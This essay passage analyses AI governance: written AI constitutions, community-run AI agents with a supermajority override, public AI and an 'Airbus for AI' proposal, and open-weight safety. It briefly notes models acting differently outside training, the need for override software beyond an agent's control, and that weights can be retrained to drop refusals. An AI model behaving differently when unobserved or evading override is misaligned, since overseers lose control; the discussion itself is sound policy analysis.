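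In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank outside reviewers and list several Claude models among the contributors. They call the document the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. It is 79 pages long, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, whereas the 2023 version was a much shorter set of principles. The change makes the public experiment harder to repeat. People can vote on 275 short statements, but the new constitution is largely explanation, which somebody would have to write before the public could vote on it.

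Whoever writes the rules, training may not produce a model that follows them. OpenAI gives four reasons why its own models don't fully match the Spec:

- Training can lag behind a new version of the text.
- It can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the text.
- It can't cover every situation that arises in real use.
- A model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

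A legislature or a citizens' assembly would face the same problems. Abiri deals with them by assuming that Constitutional AI works as its developers claim. For real control, the public would need to test how the model behaves and have the right to demand retraining if the model failed. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios for its Spec, and an independent body could build a similar set for a public constitution.

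### Agents under a community's constitution

Written constitutions for AI have also changed Schneider's mind about how online communities could govern themselves. Modular Politics relied on deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider admits that the idea hasn't caught on as he and his colleagues had hoped and is hard to build. He now suggests, "quite reluctantly", giving each community an AI agent with an administrator's powers and a constitution in plain language. Many platforms already allow bots with such powers. Members would write down how they want to run things, and the agent would work out how to do it with the platform's existing features.

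In the forum with the ban juries, the software could count the signatures on a petition but couldn't recognise a campaign of harassment. An agent might recognise one, and the constitution could require it to reject the petition. But the agent could also misjudge a petition, and it might treat two similar petitions differently.

Schneider would therefore leave some decisions to fixed rules. The constitution could set the share of votes needed to amend it and provide for ordinary votes and vetoes. A supermajority of members could override the agent. A platform that hosts many communities could also limit their constitutions with one of its own. The agent would handle most decisions that these rules don't cover, unless the members chose to give all authority to a person.

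He doesn't specify what would carry out the override. It would have to be ordinary software outside the agent's control, since otherwise the agent would be counting the votes against itself. Schneider has other doubts. Models have biases from their training, although he hopes a well-written constitution could compensate for them, and research at Metagov suggests that people may use the time they save to manage the bots.

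If the agent runs on Claude or an OpenAI model, it will also follow the community's constitution only within limits that the company has set in its own and can change. A community could avoid later changes by running an open-weight model itself, but the original training would still affect how the model behaves.

Tan works on agents at his lab, Stanford AO, which counts swarms of AI agents, vending machines and DAOs as autonomous organisations. The lab held a workshop for researchers and builders in this area on questions such as which management structures and business models work, how to measure performance, and when autonomy does harm. These questions are mostly about how to run such an organisation, while Schneider's proposal is more about how its members could overrule it.

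## Who should govern AI: communities, public bodies, companies and states

Since 2023, Tan has argued that public institutions should train more of the models that communities depend on, and should help pay for people to use them.

This work began in the summer of 2023 at DWeb Camp, the Internet Archive's gathering in California for people who want a less centralised web. Tan helped plan the AI sessions, whose speakers included OpenAI staff. He began discussing public AI there with Nick Garcia of the advocacy group Public Knowledge and SJ Klein of the Concordance Project, according to Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025). A week later, Metagov hosted a second event, AI Palace, at a palace in Germany. Metagov (2023) listed public AI among the projects that came out of it, and described it as an advocacy effort led by the three men and others.

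The Public AI Network followed that autumn. In August 2024 it launched a white paper at the Library of Congress, and Tan is one of the paper's eight authors. By October 2025 the network had more than 350 members.

Modular politics was for groups that people choose to join. Public AI has to serve everyone, including people who will never join a cooperative or go to a meeting, so the state has a role.

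### What "public" means

Tan has co-written three definitions of public AI, and they differ on who should be in charge.

In 2023 Vincent and colleagues defined public AI as publicly accessible models "funded, provisioned, and governed by governments or other public bodies", so "public" here mostly means the state. It might take the form of a national agency like a health service, a "public option" that competes with private services, or a set of organisations like libraries.

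The white paper by the Public AI Network (2024) defines public AI by its purpose of advancing the common good. Public AI must have three features: everyone can use the service free or at cost, the public has ultimate control, and no private owner can later take it over. In a footnote, the authors say they chose the word "public" to unite a coalition and hope it can be "vague but exciting". States have a leading role as investors, but free-software developers and charitable foundations can contribute too. The authors call public ownership the simple solution of the past and doubt it is feasible everywhere.

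By 2026 Tan and colleagues had set out four principles. Public money should pay for running and adapting models as well as for their initial training. Everyone should be able to build with competitive models. Institutions accountable to the public should host these models, including universities and nonprofits as well as governments, national labs and utilities. Governments should encourage or require companies to make commitments on openness, safety and community control.

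The state provides much of the funding in all three versions, but its share of control shrinks, and the 2026 principles don't include ultimate public control. A nonprofit such as the Inference Utility, one of the 2026 paper's examples, answers to its board and donors, so it can qualify as public AI without giving voters any power over it.

Using "public" vaguely helps to build a coalition, but makes it hard to tell when a project has failed to be public. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site about a report from Bertelsmann Stiftung and Open Future, instead proposes a six-level scale, from commercial services with some public attributes to fully public infrastructure. The scale covers openness, purpose and control separately.

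### The argument and its critics

Put together, the three texts make roughly this argument:

1. Being able to use a chatbot gives people no control over it.
2. Volunteers can't pay for large models.
3. Regulation can restrain companies, but it provides no service and little expertise.
4. Publicly accountable institutions can provide both.

The 2026 paper replies to five "alternative views", and each of them challenges one of these premises.

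### Access without control

Companies offer excellent models cheaply or for free, so many people see no need for control. Tan and colleagues reply that "access is not governance", because a provider can withdraw a model at any time. They cite reports that Meta will release no more Llama models after Llama 4, and Alibaba's decision in April 2026 to end free access to a coding tool. These examples are fairly weak because users could move to another company's model, and anyone who had downloaded Llama still had the weights, though its licence lets Meta revoke permission to use them.

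A better example came in June 2026, when a US export-control order required Anthropic to keep anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody until the government lifted the order. Huxiu's *拼不过中美，又不甘依附* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Brookings Institution paper, recounts the episode. It supports the worry about sudden withdrawal, but a government caused this one, and a government could do the same to a public model. Users are safe from that only if they already hold the weights or have providers in several countries.

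A related objection is that commercial sites such as Hugging Face and OpenRouter already host open models affordably, so public bodies would only add bureaucracy. Tan and colleagues answer that these sites may not last, and that public AI would support them rather than replace them. On this view, public AI is a kind of insurance against losing access, and how much a country should pay for it depends on how often it expects that to happen.

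### What volunteers can't pay for

Some open-source advocates would rather wait, since open models keep improving and may overtake private ones. Tan and colleagues point out that the most popular open models come from rich companies. In late January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, while two models built by nonprofits, Pythia and OLMo 3-7B, had 900,000 and 170,000.

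Download counts partly reflect habit. LAION is better evidence that volunteers can compete if they have access to a supercomputer. The nonprofit trained its models on public supercomputers in Germany and Italy, and they matched or beat similar private models when they came out. Its audio model, CLAP, had 14 million downloads a month. But LAION's models connect text with images or sound, and they cost far less to train than a leading language model.

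Public money has yet to do the same for language models. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, but Tan and colleagues call the quality of its models so far "unremarkable" compared with Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi. Private investors put $286 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Huxiu, an amount that neither volunteers nor most governments can match.

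### What regulation leaves out

Why should a state build AI when it could regulate the companies that already do? Vincent and colleagues call public AI both an alternative and a complement to regulation, and compare the two on several points:

- Expertise: a public body that builds AI gains practical experience. It wouldn't get this from supervising companies, even if it regulated them as tightly as electricity suppliers.
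- Contracting: governments have long experience of choosing suppliers and bringing organisations together, as they did for COVID-19 vaccines.
- Participation: experts usually draft regulations, whereas ordinary people can use a public model and see what their government has done.
- Risk: a public service has to compete for users, and the government may be liable for the harm it does. A regulator faces neither problem.

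The white paper adds that regulation lets society slow or stop AI development but not direct it. Companies can also respond to strict rules by withholding products, as Meta did with a multimodal Llama model in the European Union.

A critic could object that a state can learn about AI more cheaply by testing private models. The white paper itself lists the UK's AI Safety Institute as a public auditing service. A team that trains a modest public model may also learn little about the dangers of a frontier one. The 2026 paper's reply is that regulation is essential but can't guarantee everyone access to AI.

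That is true, but lack of access isn't most people's main complaint. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Building a public model wouldn't stop companies from developing private ones. On 29 September 2026, company leaders signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House that leaves audits to their own boards. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that it provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. California has since unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Engineers from a public AI project would be good candidates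 to staff such a system. The 2023 argument about expertise is therefore strongest as a reason to build public AI alongside regulation.

### Can public institutions do it?

The remaining objection is that public projects are slow, wasteful, open to capture by private interests and unable to attract talent. Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure after a career in government supercomputing, makes the point about talent most forcefully in *A critique of the call for public AI*. The critique addresses a 2024 report from Vanderbilt University, not Tan's work, but the white paper also expects public projects to train a new generation of public-interest technologists. Lockwood argues that such people will leave for private companies unless the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a culture that supports its best people.

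Tan and colleagues call the objection valid but point to successes such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. They cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, to show that good design can prevent capture, and add that public money can support nonprofits instead of a government department. These replies don't address Lockwood's point about pay, because the GPS and Hubble projects didn't have to compete for customers with companies that were trying to hire their engineers. Apertus shows that universities can recruit enough people to build a useful model, but it isn't close to the frontier.

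Tan and colleagues say governments needn't divert money from other priorities, because they could redirect what they already spend on AI services. This argument has some merit. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, according to Huxiu. Only some of that can go to AI, but a binding promise to buy would give a public developer its first customers.

Corporate capture of public AI funding is harder to rule out. The 2026 paper concedes that Meta and similar companies would gain if governments paid for inference, since cheaper inference makes the products built on it more profitable. A public subsidy could therefore increase the profits of the companies that public AI is supposed to counterbalance.

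### Airbus for AI

If one country can't afford a frontier AI model, several might be able to build one together. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) proposed that "middle powers" such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the UK combine their existing efforts in a Public AI Company. The company would be modelled on Airbus, which European governments created when their separate aircraft makers couldn't compete with Boeing. Tan and Jackson wrote the August 2025 policy brief with Robin Berjon, a research fellow at Metagov, and Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge.

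The brief describes a "middle powers' dilemma": each way for such a country to get advanced AI has a serious drawback. The authors rate the options like this:

| Option | Competitive? | Creates public value? | Protects sovereignty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import private models (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Yes | No | No |
| Import open models (Meta, DeepSeek) | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Back national companies (Mistral) | Partly | Partly | Partly |
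| Fund a national lab (Swiss AI) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fund a research consortium (OpenEuroLLM) | No | Yes | Yes |

National companies are rated only "partly" on sovereignty because a foreign buyer may take them over. For instance, the American chipmaker AMD bought Finland's Silo AI after public supercomputers had supported Silo's work. To show how far behind the middle powers were, the authors noted that in mid-2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's Le Chat had less than 4% even in France. Those figures are now well over a year old.

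The company would work roughly as follows:

1. Each country chooses a "national entity". This could be a company such as Mistral, a public lab such as Spain's supercomputing centre in Barcelona, or a new partnership.
2. The entities pool computing power and experts to pre-train shared models, and sell them under a common brand through a single interface for developers.
3. Each entity adapts the models to its own language and culture, runs them in local data centres and deals with the public.

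The authors compare the entities to national airlines, which own and fly the planes that Airbus builds. Under the brief's proposal, each country would decide whether to make its entity a regulated public utility that earns a capped return on its computing infrastructure. The 2026 paper describes all the entities as utilities.

The company would begin with "four labs, not twenty" to avoid endless negotiation, though the brief says elsewhere that two would be enough to start. Ten people could build a first product in three months from existing open models, using 100,000 GPU-hours that cost about $150,000. That would test whether the labs can cooperate and whether anybody wants the product, but it would reveal very little about pre-training. At the same hourly price, OpenEuroLLM's whole allocation of 10 million hours is worth about $15 million, while the brief puts the cost of a leading frontier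 model at $2 billion.

Later estimates are much higher. In a June 2026 interview with Reed, a podcast host, the policy researcher Anton Leicht put the cost of a joint frontier project at about $500 billion over four years. He thinks it probably won't happen, because governments would be borrowing for a venture with no business case and the United States could pressure them to stop. The UK, one of the proposed members, also has a legal problem. Its AI minister said in September 2026 that British copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). Britain could still test or host models its partners had trained.

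The brief also assumed that speculative money for frontier training was running out, which would leave an opening for a public competitor. But in November 2026 Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. The brief's assumption that language models are becoming interchangeable commodities has held up better. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* observed in May 2026 that the gap between the best models was still small. If models are interchangeable, a slightly weaker public one is more useful, but buyers also need it less because they can switch between private suppliers.

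Some people who want public alternatives don't think they must compete at the frontier. *Public AI* recommends reducing dependence instead of competing with commercial systems. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that middle powers can't match the United States or China at every layer, but need enough capacity to still have a choice. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, rejects the idea that Europe should make almost any concession for access to American models, such as offering cloud companies cheap energy and easier permits.

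Tan has argued for both a cautious and an ambitious approach. In an October 2025 article, Taylor and Tan (2025) advised middle powers to start with problems where the data and technology are mature and citizens can see the benefit. They also wrote, in the Dhaka Courier's version of the article, that closing the gap with models like GPT-5 would take "bolder action". The cautious approach looks much more realistic in late 2026.

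### Speed or a vote

Tan and colleagues want the company to act with "the speed and coherence of a single lab" and its managers to make commercial decisions to suit customers, "not political favor". They have good reason, because political infighting damaged Gaia-X, Europe's attempt at a shared cloud system, which the brief cites as a warning. To prevent the same thing, they rule out permanent national quotas and call for a plan to close the company if it misses its targets.

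But voters influence a public company mainly through politicians, so a rule that keeps ministers out of its decisions also keeps voters out. The white paper said the public would have ultimate control. The brief instead proposes "public engagement" by the national entities and transparent governance on the model of CERN, where only member states vote. In a country that chose the utility model, a commission could cap prices, order safety audits and make the entity spend part of its earnings on public datasets. Even there, voters would elect a government, which would presumably appoint the commissioners, and they would regulate only one member of the company.

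The design would allow a real vote, although the authors don't propose one. Each national entity does its own post-training, so its citizens could help write the rules for how their country's model behaves without delaying the shared pre-training. The company would still make the decisions about training data, so the writers in the workshops, who insisted on consent, would have no more say than they have over Apertus.

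### Safety and harm to outsiders

At DWeb Camp in 2023, Tan wasn't sure that AI should be open at all. Aza Raskin, of the Center for Humane Technology, had described a future in which open-source AI lets anyone design viruses, impersonate public figures or manipulate elections. A panel of developers agreed that it was too late to stop open-source AI from spreading. Elefante, Fan and colleagues, in *DWeb Camp*, quote Tan's closing remarks: "I honestly wrestle with this. I honestly do not know". He compared the question to asking whether a society can be so open that it causes its own downfall.

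In the 2023 paper, Vincent and colleagues describe two ways to prevent misuse: monitor how people use a model, or govern how developers make it. They emphasize the second, partly because models on private devices are so hard to monitor. This works for some dangers, since developers can, for instance, exclude weapon-making instructions from the training data. But anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing requests. The paper allows for a public model whose weights stay partly secret, and a public body could prevent such retraining by keeping the weights private and offering only a hosted service, but communities would then be unable to run the model on their own computers.

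By 2026 Tan and colleagues had admitted that open models are often less safe than closed ones. Many open models are research projects that their makers never prepared for general use. Safety testing and monitoring need steady funding, which volunteers lack. The authors suggest that public funders could pay for this work and require developers to give auditors access. That would help well-meaning hosts, but it would not stop someone from downloading a model to misuse it.

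A community's consent doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose a club of 500 amateur biologists runs an open-weight model and votes 480 to 20 to remove its refusals on dangerous viruses. The vote is fair, and the members may be willing to accept the risk to themselves. But an outbreak would spread beyond the club. The 20 who voted against the change can leave the club, but people in the next town had no vote and can't opt out of the risk.

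Members' consent can settle only questions where the members bear most of the consequences, such as whether a model trains on their writing or who may read their chats. Companies likewise can't settle questions where outsiders bear the consequences. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits, and Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that choice.

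Modular Politics dealt with a similar problem by letting the platform set limits that every group on it had to follow. For AI, a state could forbid what endangers outsiders and let communities decide the rest. But downloaded weights cross borders, as a virus does. If four countries in an Airbus for AI voted to release a dangerous model, they would impose the risk on everyone else, much as the biology club did. The limits on such models would have to come from agreements between states. Tan and colleagues touch on this when they describe a proposed auditing standard whose top level would be strict enough for international safety agreements, and suggest that public AI could help meet it.
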